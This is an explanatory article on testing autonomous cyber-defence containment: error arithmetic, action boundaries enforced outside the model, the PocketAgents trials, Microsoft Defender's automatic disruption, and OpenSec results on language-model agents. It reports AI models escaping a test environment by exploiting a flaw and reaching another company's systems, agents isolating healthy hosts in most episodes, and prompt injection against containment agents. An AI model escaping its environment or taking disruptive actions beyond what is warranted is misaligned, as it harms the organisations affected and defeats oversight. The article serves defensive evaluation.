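# Testing autonomous containment in cyber defence before it is switched on

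## What is autonomous containment, and why test it first?

In cyber defence, containment means an action that limits an attacker's reach, such as cutting a computer off from the network, blocking traffic to an address or disabling an account. It does not remove the attacker or repair any damage. Containment is autonomous when software selects the action and carries it out without a person approving it. Organisations want this because some attacks finish before anyone has read the alert. But the action has the same effect whether or not there is an attack. Isolating a healthy file server denies it to its users about as thoroughly as an attacker could. An organisation therefore needs to know how often such mistakes will happen, and how quickly it can undo them, before it gives software authority over live machines.

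### One workstation, from alert to release

Suppose an accounts clerk's workstation starts behaving as if it has ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The workstation runs endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which records activity, detects attacks and can act on the machine.

The EDR software records one process rewriting four hundred documents in a minute and changing their file extensions. This activity matches a detection rule, so the software raises an alert. The alert shows only that the pattern occurred, and an administrator's bulk-conversion script can produce the same pattern.

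So the system checks which program launched the process, whether a known publisher signed it, whether the process has tried to delete the backup copies that Windows keeps on the disk, and whether the workstation is opening shared folders on other machines. Deleting the backup copies is strong evidence of ransomware, because ransomware often does it and a conversion script has little reason to. Each check takes time, during which the process keeps encrypting files.

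The system then decides how to respond. It compares the evidence with a threshold and looks up what kind of machine this is, because a clerk's workstation and the payroll server need different responses. It could do nothing, ask an analyst, stop the process or isolate the workstation, and in this case it isolates the workstation. It commands the EDR software to drop every network connection except the one to the EDR management server, because without that connection nobody could release the machine remotely.

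An isolation command may not take effect after it is sent. The workstation may have lost power, or the attacker may have disabled the EDR software first. Confirming containment means checking that the machine acknowledged the command, that its traffic stopped, and that the encryption stopped too. Isolation protects the shared folders, but the process can still encrypt files on the local disk while offline.

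The last step is release. If the analyst finds ransomware, technicians rebuild the machine before they reconnect it. If the cause was a conversion script, the analyst lifts the isolation and checks that the clerk can work again. This second case is a false containment, an action against a legitimate machine. The time to restore is the time from the false containment until the analyst confirms that the clerk can work again.

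### What each action interrupts

Stopping a process is the narrowest of the usual actions. On a workstation, the user may lose an unsaved spreadsheet. On a server, the process may be a database, and every application that relies on it stops too. Ending a session forces the user to log in again and can abort whatever was running, but an attacker who has the password can also log back in.

Disabling an account shuts a person out of email, files and most other things at once. It can do more harm when the account belongs to software. Many organisations run nightly backups or payment jobs under such service accounts, and these jobs may fail quietly, hours after the account is disabled. Blocking an IP address stops traffic to or from that address. Hundreds of unrelated websites can share one address at a hosting company, so a block aimed at a malicious site may also cut staff off from a supplier's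 site. Isolating a host interrupts everything the machine does over the network, for its user and for anyone else who depends on it.

The target therefore matters at least as much as the type of action. An action's blast radius is everything it can disrupt, including services that depend on its target.

### Four kinds of system

A fixed playbook is a sequence of steps that engineers write in advance. For example, if a particular alert fires on a workstation and the process has deleted backup copies, the playbook isolates the workstation and notifies the analyst on duty. The same inputs always give the same action, which makes playbooks the easiest systems to test. They go wrong in situations their writers did not foresee.

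Commercial EDR products also have built-in containment. The vendor's detection model scores activity, and if the score is high enough, the product stops the process or isolates the host. Customers can typically set how readily it acts and which machines it must leave alone. They generally cannot inspect the model, and the vendor may update it overnight. Any earlier test results would then be for a somewhat different product.

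Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions in a simulated network. The agent receives a numerical reward when the network stays healthy, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found that researchers had focused on detecting attacks and largely neglected responding to them, and that nobody had yet put an autonomous defence system into operation. They must have meant learning agents, since playbooks that could isolate a machine were already on sale. The simulated networks were also simple, with fewer variables and possibilities than Go or Atari games. An agent that does well in such a simulation still has to work in a real network that differs from it.

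Language-model agents are the newest kind. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes them as a large language model joined to tools, outside data, memory and planning workflows. Such an agent can read an unfamiliar alert and work out a response that no playbook contains. The agencies warn that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. One successful test run is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable. They also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A containment agent reads emails, file names and logs, and an attacker controls much of that material. These agents also find ways to act that their designers did not plan for. In July the Australian Signals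 Directorate (2026) described an OpenAI test, run with the usual safeguards off, in which models exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment and then reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Real products may mix these kinds. A language model that can only choose among twelve fixed playbooks is much easier to test than one that can issue any command.

### Who approves, and when

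Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* summarises interim advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews what the system does.

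With a human in the loop, the system needs an analyst's approval before it isolates the clerk's workstation, which may take a long time at three in the morning. With a human on the loop, an analyst monitors the system and can reverse the isolation, but the containment is still autonomous because it takes effect before anyone approves it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the analyst notices in time and has a working way to intervene. If nobody is reviewing, an error may go unnoticed until the clerk calls the next morning.

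Human approval can also become a formality. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists overreliance on AI and oversight fatigue among the risks, and an analyst who has approved ninety requests in a shift is unlikely to examine the next one closely. The document advises human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", but it also allows autonomous actions that are narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible. Every containment action changes the state of something, so a strict reading of the first recommendation would rule out autonomous containment. The two recommendations are probably best read as letting people approve a defined class of action on a defined class of machine in advance. The declared and enforced set of these permissions is the system's action boundary, and it needs its own tests.

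### Counting the errors

A false positive is a benign case that the system acts on, and a false negative is a real attack that it does nothing about. The table gives invented counts for a month in which a system examined 10,020 suspicious cases.

| | Real attack | Benign activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System contained it | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| System did nothing | 2 | 9,950 | 9,952 |
| Total | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |

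The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases on which the system acts, here 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of its containment actions that hit a real threat, here 18 out of 68, or about 26%. Both figures describe the same month, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.5% rate even though nearly three in four containments fell on legitimate users.

The gap arises because attacks are rare. If the same system faced 200 attacks in the month and still caught nine in ten, its precision would rise to 78% (180 out of 230) with the false-positive rate unchanged. A test full of simulated attacks will therefore overstate the precision of a system that will mostly watch ordinary work. The false-positive rate can also mislead, because it depends on what counts as a case. If every program launch on every machine counts, the denominator runs to millions and almost any system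 looks careful. How often real systems contain the wrong thing has to be measured.

### The pressure for speed

In September 2026 there was still no surge in attacks to match the warnings about AI, but by 24 November the NCSC was reporting one. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers built for authorised break-ins and that criminals now use. The agency said that such tools made attackers faster and more persistent and cut their costs (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave intruders a foothold for later (Faisal, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, 2026). A week later the NCSC warned of a further step up, because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's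 AI Security Institute had built (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026).

The NCSC's long-term answer is Cyber Shield, which it set out in July 2026. The plan pairs "red" AI agents that probe networks for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC justifies the plan partly by arguing that attackers will soon run whole intrusions autonomously. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six functions the system would need. At least two involve containment: agents would detect and contain threats they learn about from one another, and automated workflows would block malicious domains across the whole country. A false positive in a national block would disrupt far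 more than one at a single company. Much of this is still a plan. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not exist, and the NCSC has given no timeline.

Faster attacks justify autonomous containment less directly than it first appears. The NCSC found no new weaknesses behind the autumn attacks, and in December it advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Michael Jepson of the security firm CybaVerse similarly told Computer Weekly that many of today's intruders get in through weak passwords and misconfigurations, which an AI agent would not necessarily flag. Machine speed is not new either. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points to WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that spread from computer to computer with no human steering and reached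 between 3 and 16 million of them. WannaCry undermines the idea that AI has created a wholly new emergency, but it also shows that nine years ago an attack could already spread faster than people could approve a response.

### The case for holding back

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), published in September, makes the case for restraint. In it, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, sets out his reasoning. An attacker gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit works or the malware "calls home", and automated tools do well with signals like that. Defenders often have no such signal. If a workstation stays quiet after isolation, the system may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no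 attack. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad firewall rule breaks a live business function. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a botched defence that does the same.

Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, and that agentic defence is not yet ready to be relied on. He offers five factors for judging what to automate: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one clerk's workstation is suitable for automation on most of these factors, but disabling a service account that runs payments is unsuitable on nearly all of them.

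The joint guidance of 1 May 2026 is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences. Designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Until evaluation methods mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. The guidance is mainly about agents built on language models, so it does not settle what a fixed playbook may do, though much of its reasoning also applies to playbooks. The agencies do not give a measured error rate below which autonomy becomes acceptable. In its guidance on cyber defence, the Australian agency says that vendor claims and demonstrations are not enough and that organisations should test AI tools in their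 own environment before production use.

### Acting wrongly and acting too late

Such a test has to weigh two errors against each other, and the table of counts shows only part of the second. If the system isolates the clerk's workstation ten minutes after the ransomware has finished encrypting the shared drive, that still counts as a success in the table. Lohn and colleagues give a real case of detection without timely action. On the eve of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, attackers released HermeticWiper, malware that leaves computers unable to start. Engineers analysed it and published signatures within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian machines at least a month later.

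Whether the system should act now depends on *p*, the probability on the evidence so far that the attack is real; *L*, the damage that acting now would avert if it is real; and *C*, the damage that acting would do if it is not. Acting now is better than doing nothing when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). If wrongly isolating the workstation does 1 unit of damage and isolating it in time averts 49, the system should act when *p* exceeds 2%. For a server where the wrong action does three times the damage that the right one averts, it should wait until *p* exceeds 75%. Collecting more evidence improves the estimate of *p* but takes time, and *L* shrinks with every folder that the ransomware encrypts, while *C* stays the same.

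## Which actions may it take alone, and how is that limit tested?

The threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*) is only as accurate as the system's estimate of *C*. If the system mistakes the payroll server for a spare test machine, it will greatly underestimate the harm of isolating that server and act on too little evidence. An action boundary limits the damage from such mistakes by ruling out some actions however confident the system is, but it has to be enforced by software separate from the system.

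### A boundary borrowed from self-driving cars

The developers of a self-driving car declare its operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive itself. These might be motorways in dry weather, and outside them the car has to hand over to a driver or stop. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, published in October, applied the idea to cyber defence. They define the boundary as

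*ODD* ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

where *A* is the set of asset classes, *T* the time windows, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible responses. The right-hand side contains every combination of the four, and the boundary is the subset that the organisation permits. With five asset classes, three time windows, three sensitivity levels and six responses, there are 270 combinations to decide on. Each permission belongs to a whole combination, so an organisation can let the system isolate a file server in normal operation and forbid the same isolation during a migration.

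The table condenses an example that Kang and colleagues give for a company's security team.

| | Allowed | Forbidden | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production endpoints, sandboxed identities | Production access roles, customer-facing services | Two people must approve |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved low-change windows | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change-freeze windows | The system only advises if information about changes is missing or stale |
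| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets | Someone must authorise the action explicitly beforehand |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic down, isolate one host | Revoke credentials across the organisation, change policy across several customers' systems | The deployment loses its certified standing |

This boundary is cautious, because ransomware does most of its damage on production machines, and a system that could isolate only non-production ones would leave most of the work to people. The framework therefore allows exceptions that depend on context. Kang and colleagues write these as a predicate Φ(ω, *c*), which is true or false for a combination ω in an observable context *c*, such as the severity of the incident or the age of the latest attestation (signed evidence that a machine or program is in a known state). In their example,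 the system may temporarily isolate a production machine if there is a high-severity sign of ransomware and a fresh attestation.

The definition does not quite fit that example, because it applies Φ to combinations already inside the boundary, whereas isolating a production machine is outside it to begin with. An organisation that adopted the framework would do better to list its exceptions separately and give each one an expiry time. The exception can also widen the system's authority just when the system is wrong, because a false ransomware alarm still counts as a high-severity sign of ransomware. The attestation protects against this only if it covers what the server is supposed to be doing that night.

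Alongside the boundary there are four control states, which set how freely the system may act at a given moment:

- **Advisory:** the system proposes an action and a person approves it.
- **Reversible:** the system acts alone, but only where it can undo the action within a set time. A host quarantine that takes minutes to lift would qualify.
- **High-impact:** people authorise the action beforehand and must review it afterwards. Freezing the account that a critical program runs under is an example.
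- **Halt:** the system stops acting and keeps only a minimum of authority.

Alarms, overrides by staff and failed integrity checks on updates can all move the system from one state to another.

### Two mistakes, worked through

In the first of two scenarios, a defence agent detects that a critical application server is renaming files in bulk. It isolates the server, ends its sessions and freezes its service principal, the identity under which the server's software logs in. But the renaming was an approved migration, and the isolation disrupts a service that customers use. When Kang and colleagues apply their audit checks to the case, logging, human oversight and rollback all pass. Only the boundary check fails, because the declared boundary did not account for the migration window.

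That verdict comes after the event. If the boundary does not mention the migration, the enforcing software has no basis for blocking the action at the time, unless it treats missing information about changes as a reason to stop. Kang and colleagues first propose that the system drop to the advisory state when it lacks that information. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and would suspend the system's authority after repeated false positives on the same class of critical asset. Mass renaming and changed file extensions are not independent signs, because a migration can produce both. Deletion of the backup copies would be a much better second sign.

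The scenario also shows how easily people misclassify an action. Kang and colleagues use freezing a service principal on a critical workload as their example of a high-impact action, yet they place this scenario's whole response, including the freeze, in the reversible state. If the framework's designers can put one action in two classes, a security team working through 270 combinations probably will too. A response with several steps should take the class of its most disruptive step.

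In the second scenario, maintenance causes a clock to drift. Many login systems ask for a short code that an app calculates from a shared secret and the current time, so correct codes start to fail. A credential-protection agent mistakes the burst of failures for credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen passwords in bulk. The agent has authority to revoke credentials across the whole organisation, and it locks out large numbers of legitimate users.

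The agent acted without any signal that maintenance was under way and without a cap on the number of accounts it could affect. Nobody had tested it against clock drift, and it alerted people only after the lockout. Kang and colleagues would remove organisation-wide revocation from the agent's default authority and require approval from both the security supervisor and the identity system's owner. During maintenance, or when clocks disagree, the agent should only advise or halt. Narrower responses would still be possible, such as slowing login attempts, asking for extra proof of identity or blocking only the source of the attempts.

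Both scenarios are invented cases that Kang and colleagues reasoned through without running an agent or measuring a working security team. The cases are useful as test material, but they don't show how often such mistakes happen or how many the framework would prevent.

### Why the limit belongs outside the model

Testing a defence system differs from testing how a car handles weather because attackers have strong reason to deceive the system. Kang and colleagues point out that the logs and guardrails are targets too.

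The simplest way to limit a language-model agent is to write a rule into its prompt, such as "never disable an administrator's account". But the model processes that rule along with everything else it reads, which leaves the limit open to prompt injection. A thousand test runs without a violation would not show that the agent will resist the next log line an attacker crafts. A separate program that checks each requested action against a list of what the agent may do gives the same answer to the same request every time. Nothing the model reads can change that list, and it stays the same when a vendor updates its detection model.

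This works only if the agent can act solely through the separate program and that program looks up the facts itself. The agent must therefore not hold credentials that let it command the EDR software directly. If the program relies on the agent's claim that a target is a test machine, anyone who deceives the agent also gets past the boundary.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026; released in May, revised in September) describes a system of this kind and tests it against simulated attacks. Each agent consists of three files. The prompt contains the language model's instructions for investigating, and the context file describes the network, including its trusted parts and expected services. The manifest specifies what triggers the agent, which actions it may request, which fields its report must contain and how many queries it may make. The model can search records of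 network activity through a read-only interface but cannot run commands.

At the end of its investigation the model has to produce a typed report, a structured record whose named fields each hold a fixed kind of value. For suspected data theft, these include the destination, the amount of data and a true-or-false field that confirms the transfer. Validation then has three parts:

1. The report must parse, with every required field present and of the right type.
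2. The requested action must be on the manifest's list.
3. The target must appear in the records that the agent retrieved, which guards against invented addresses.

The software enforces the first two checks before it acts. If a report passes both and confirms an attack, the software blocks the network endpoint identified in the report. Barbieri and colleagues applied the third check only after each run, using the saved query results.

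### What happened in 18 attacks

The trials used a simulated small company network and an attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware campaign that hit Colonial Pipeline. One agent looked for command and control, the channel through which an attacker steers compromised machines, and the other looked for data leaving the network. Barbieri and colleagues ran each agent three times with each of three language models. They had planned 36 runs with six models, but the providers rejected the requests for three of them before any investigation began.

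| Model | Attack contained | Report rejected | Decided not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 contained attacks, one machine was infected and no files left the network. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, not counting the time taken to detect the attack. In the other five trials, the attack ran to completion, infecting seven machines and stealing four files.

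All four rejections were caused by format errors. In three of them, GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis in prose instead of a report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight intermediate reports but left the report out of its final answer. The software ignored the earlier reports, a rule Barbieri and colleagues defend because an agent may since have discarded the evidence behind them. The rule is sensible, but here a format error did as much damage as a missed attack, so the software should alert an analyst as soon as it rejects an answer. GPT-5.2, the newest of the three models, made no format errors, and much stronger models are now available, so these errors may soon be a small part of the problem.

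The trials provide much less evidence about the boundary itself. No model requested an action outside its manifest, so the check that refuses forbidden actions was never triggered. None of the three checks tests whether the agent is allowed to act against the particular target it names. If an attacker tricked the agent into naming the company's own update server, a well-formed report would pass all three, provided the server appeared in the records. In terms of the SecODD formula, PocketAgents enforces *P*, but *A*, *T* and *D* depend on how the model interprets the context file.

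Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that the software does not yet support exceptions by role, review by several people, or blocks that expire. They also ran no trials with only benign activity, so their results do not include a false-positive rate.

A boundary should specify how much of a target an action may affect. In one trial, a web server was sending harmless monitoring traffic and the attacker's traffic to the same outside address, on different ports. The agent identified the malicious port, and the software blocked only that port at the address. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too, so "block an address" and "block one port at an address" should be separate entries in the list of responses.

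### What Microsoft Defender may do alone

Microsoft Defender already contains attacks on customers' networks without approval, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender can disable a compromised account or "contain" the user, which restricts the account on protected machines but leaves it active in the identity system. It can also block communication with a suspicious device, including an unmanaged one known only by its IP address.

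In May 2026 Microsoft added automatic isolation as a preview. It covers only workstations enrolled in Defender for Endpoint, the company's EDR product. Microsoft says the isolation is time-limited, keeps the workstation connected to the security services, and can exempt services the customer names. In the case Microsoft published, at the direct-selling firm QNET, isolation was complete 128 seconds after the first alerts. The decision to isolate took 102 of those seconds.

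Isolating a critical server could stop a business from working, so Defender restricts only the network functions that the attacker is using, according to *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025). These servers include domain controllers, which check logins across a Windows network; DNS servers, which translate names into addresses; and DHCP servers, which assign addresses to machines. Excluding them from containment altogether would be risky. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* reports that more than 78% of human-operated attacks breach a domain controller, and that in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware.

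The same article describes an attack on a manufacturer in which Defender contained two administrator accounts, but the attacker then logged in to the domain controller with another. Defender restricted that account and the domain controller, and blocked the attempt to encrypt other machines. Microsoft says this kind of containment keeps login services running but does not report how often logins fail during it, so a customer would have to measure that.

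All of this depends on Defender identifying each machine correctly. It automatically classifies assets by role and criticality, and the classification guides every decision (DorFenigshtein, 2025, *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*). Critical servers have less routine activity, so Defender can also act on weaker signals there. A wrong label could therefore lead Defender to fully isolate a domain controller labelled as a workstation, or to act on weak evidence against a workstation labelled as a critical server.

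Customers can further restrict what the system does alone. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exclude user accounts, IP addresses and groups of devices. Device groups have five settings: full automation, three levels of partial approval, and no automated response. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they can weaken protection against sophisticated attacks. Customers have to open a support case to turn off the whole feature.

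The warning is fair, because if an attacker takes over an excluded account, Defender will not contain it automatically. But the vendor does not suffer the consequences of a wrong containment, and for a few assets those are far worse than the consequences of waiting for a person. An emergency administrator account, which staff need in order to undo everything else, is the clearest case for an exclusion.

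SecODD and PocketAgents permit only what someone has listed, whereas Defender may act on any eligible asset that nobody has excluded. A new service account therefore falls within Defender's authority until someone excludes it. The documented exclusions specify accounts and machines but not times, so a team planning a bulk migration would have to add an exclusion beforehand and remember to remove it afterwards.

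### When permitted actions add up

A boundary like the SecODD formula is applied to one action at a time, so it may permit disabling each account in turn until nobody can log in. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tested this in a laboratory network with 18 accounts, and Defender's automated actions disabled all of them, including the domain administrator's, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026). Microsoft declined to comment on the study but told CSO Online that customers can adjust automation levels, exclude assets and reverse actions. Enriquez calls for system-wide limits and for safeguards based on an account's privileges.

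One such limit is a cumulative cap, *K*, on the number of containments in force within a group of assets. If *n* are already in force, the enforcing program allows another only if *n* + 1 ≤ *K*. With a cap of three, 15 of the 18 accounts in that laboratory would have kept working. The administrator's account could still have been one of the three contained, so it needs its own protection.

The cap should count containments still in force, because a limit of five an hour would let 40 build up over an eight-hour shift if nobody released any. Groups should follow dependencies. For example, if a company has two DNS servers, the system may isolate either one but never both, so *K* is 1 for that group. Every agent has to share the same count, and the program must handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, it could approve two requests that arrive together when only one place is left.

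A cap also limits the response to a real attack. If a worm infects 50 workstations and the cap is ten, 40 stay connected until a person raises the limit. An attacker who knows about the cap could use it up with decoys. The system should therefore call someone urgently when it reaches the cap, and the organisation should set *K* by how many machines it can do without.

### The boundary tests

Engineers can test the boundary by replacing the model with a script that sends requests straight to the enforcing program. The script can request a forbidden action every second, so engineers don't have to wait for the model to request one, which may take months. The table gives six cases with illustrative limits.

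| Case | Request | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Isolate an ordinary workstation in normal hours, with current information about changes | The workstation loses every connection except the one to its management server, and nothing else changes |
| Forbidden action | Revoke credentials across the organisation, with confidence in the attack set to 100% | The program refuses, no account changes, and an analyst gets an alert |
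| Missing or stale context | Isolate an application server when the change calendar is unavailable, or one minute past its maximum age | The system drops to the advisory state, and an analyst decides |
| Wrong asset label | Isolate a domain controller that the inventory lists as a workstation | The program finds that a second source disagrees, applies the stricter rule and asks an analyst |
| Malformed command | Block traffic with the target missing, or with a whole network in a field meant for one address | The program rejects the command without guessing at its meaning, and alerts an analyst at once because the attack may be real |
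| Permitted actions that exceed a cap | Disable four accounts where the cap is three, with the last two requests arriving together | Three accounts are disabled, and the fourth request waits for a person |

The first row is included because a program that refused every action would never take a forbidden one but would still be useless. Testers should check each result on the target itself, since a log entry that reads "refused" does not prove that the account still works. They should also bypass the enforcing program and try the forbidden actions with the agent's own credentials, which the EDR software should reject.

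Testers can check a program that follows fixed rules against every combination in the boundary. A script could run all 270 combinations from the earlier example in minutes, and rerun them after each change to the policy or the software. A single wrong answer is a failure, no matter how many others are right. The cap and stale-context rules need tests on both sides of the limit, such as the third and fourth accounts.

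The wrong-label case is the hardest to pass. The program can catch a bad label only if it has a second source to check it against, and both sources may share the same mistake. If they do, the action will go through, and only the cap and a quick reversal will limit the harm. Testers should also compare the labels on a sample of machines with what those machines actually do.

Customers of a commercial product usually cannot replace its model with a script. They can, however, run an authorised attack simulation against two test machines in a separate network, one of them excluded from containment, and check that the product contains only the other. The same simulation can show whether a newly created account has the protection its owner expects.

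## How often does it contain the wrong thing?

A system can pass every boundary test and still isolate a healthy workstation, because boundaries only limit which actions it can take. How often those actions target real threats depends on how well the system tells attacks from ordinary work and, as the earlier table of counts showed, on how rare attacks are.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 benign events and 5 attacks a day. The system contains 90% of the attacks, and its false-positive rate is 0.001%, so it acts on one benign event in 100,000. On an average day it makes 4.5 correct containments and 10 false ones. Its precision is 4.5 out of 14.5, or 31%.

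With *A* attacks and *B* benign events a day, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = *dA* / (*dA* + *fB*)

A precision of 99% allows one false containment for every 99 correct ones. At 4.5 correct containments a day, that means 0.045 false ones a day, or one every 22 days. Reaching that precision would require a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100 million, some 220 times lower than before. Better detection alone barely helps, since catching all five attacks would raise precision only to 33%.

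Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a small site that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real. With 70% detection, the figure is 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. His main worry was that staff would stop believing the alarms, and he thought most would do so by the time half were false. Autonomous containment removes that problem but creates a worse one, because the software keeps acting on false alarms no matter how many there have been.

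Real alert queues contain few attacks too. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites Yang and colleagues' four-year study of security operations centres, the teams that monitor networks for attacks. Analysts there faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% came from true attacks. A system that caught 90% of those attack alerts would have to act on fewer than one benign alert in a million to reach 99% precision.

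A precision of 31% may be high enough. In the earlier examples, the system should isolate the clerk's workstation if the probability of a real attack exceeds 2%, but should isolate the server only above 75%. Those thresholds apply to each action, whereas precision is an average. If a system correctly isolated 980 workstations and isolated 20 servers, 10 of them wrongly, its overall precision would still be 99%. Testers should therefore measure precision separately for each type of action and class of asset.

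Requiring a second sign of attack can raise precision considerably. If a second check confirms 90% of the real attacks that the first one caught, and only 1% of the false alarms, the 10 false containments a day fall to 0.1 and the correct ones to 4.05, for a precision of 98%. But this needs the two signs to be independent. If a file migration tends to set off both, and the second check confirms half the false alarms, five false containments a day remain and precision is only 45%. The second check also takes time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma: acting on every signal costs too much when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise.

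### OpenSec: four models with containment tools

A language-model agent can look for the second sign itself, so it might avoid many of these mistakes. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), released in January, tested whether such agents do. Each episode simulates one incident, which starts with a phishing email. The attacker then uses the stolen credentials, moves to other machines, reaches data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker but can choose only moves that fit this sequence.

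The defending agent has 15 steps. It can search logs and open emails and alerts, and it can isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user. It finishes by submitting a report. Containment is scored from the actions the agent took, regardless of what its report says. The simulation runs no real malware.

Barnes ran four models on 40 episodes each. The table gives episode counts calculated from the published percentages. "Evidence first" is the share of containment actions that the agent took after fetching trusted evidence about the target.

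| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Evidence first | Average step of first containment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 37.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 39.2% | 10.6 | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 42.9% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 54.2% | 9.0 | 3.45 |

The models contained something in 62.5–100% of episodes and made at least one wrong containment in 45–82.5%. When they acted, they all identified the real threat, but they usually contained something healthy as well.

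The 45–82.5% that Barnes calls a false-positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one mistake, even if the other actions were correct. The error rate per action was much lower. There were 0.42 to 0.44 wrong containments for every correct one, which suggests that about 30% of actions were wrong. (Barnes calls this ratio "blast radius", though it counts mistakes and doesn't measure what they disrupt.) An agent that is wrong 30% of the time and takes five independent actions will make at least one mistake in 83% of episodes. The 30% is the right number for comparing OpenSec with a vendor's precision figure.

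Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment, and Barnes describes it as partly calibrated. The count is low largely because it contained nothing in 15 of the 40 episodes, even though every episode included a real attack. It contained something healthy in 18 of the 25 episodes where it acted, or 72%, slightly worse than DeepSeek's 70%.

The reward, OpenSec's overall score, is a poor measure of how often a model contains the wrong thing. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, so a containment raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The penalties for wrong containments are also capped, and there is no penalty for failing to contain the attacker. DeepSeek earned the highest reward despite a wrong containment in 65% of its episodes, and the model with the fewest such episodes earned the lowest.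 Barnes acknowledges that the reward is not enough to judge whether a model is ready for deployment.

The exact numbers deserve some caution. The paper reports 20 standard-difficulty scenarios in one place and 40 in another, so it is unclear whether each model faced 40 different incidents. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Every episode included an attack, so OpenSec cannot show how often an agent would contain something when there is no attack.

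### Have newer models learned restraint?

Barnes later extended the test to eight models in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), which reports wrong containments in 45–97.5% of episodes, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fetched trusted evidence before 72.2% of its actions, the highest rate of the eight, but still made a wrong containment in 92.5% of episodes, compared with 45% for its predecessor.

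Those two results for Sonnet 4.6 are consistent because the evidence measure records only whether the agent looked at the evidence. An agent can open a verified log about a healthy server, find nothing wrong and isolate the server anyway. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index*, the project's public leaderboard, ranks models by this measure but also shows the harm from false positives, which buyers should check first.

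Much stronger models have since replaced all of these and may do better. But a newer model can be worse in this respect, as Sonnet 4.6 was compared with Sonnet 4.5.

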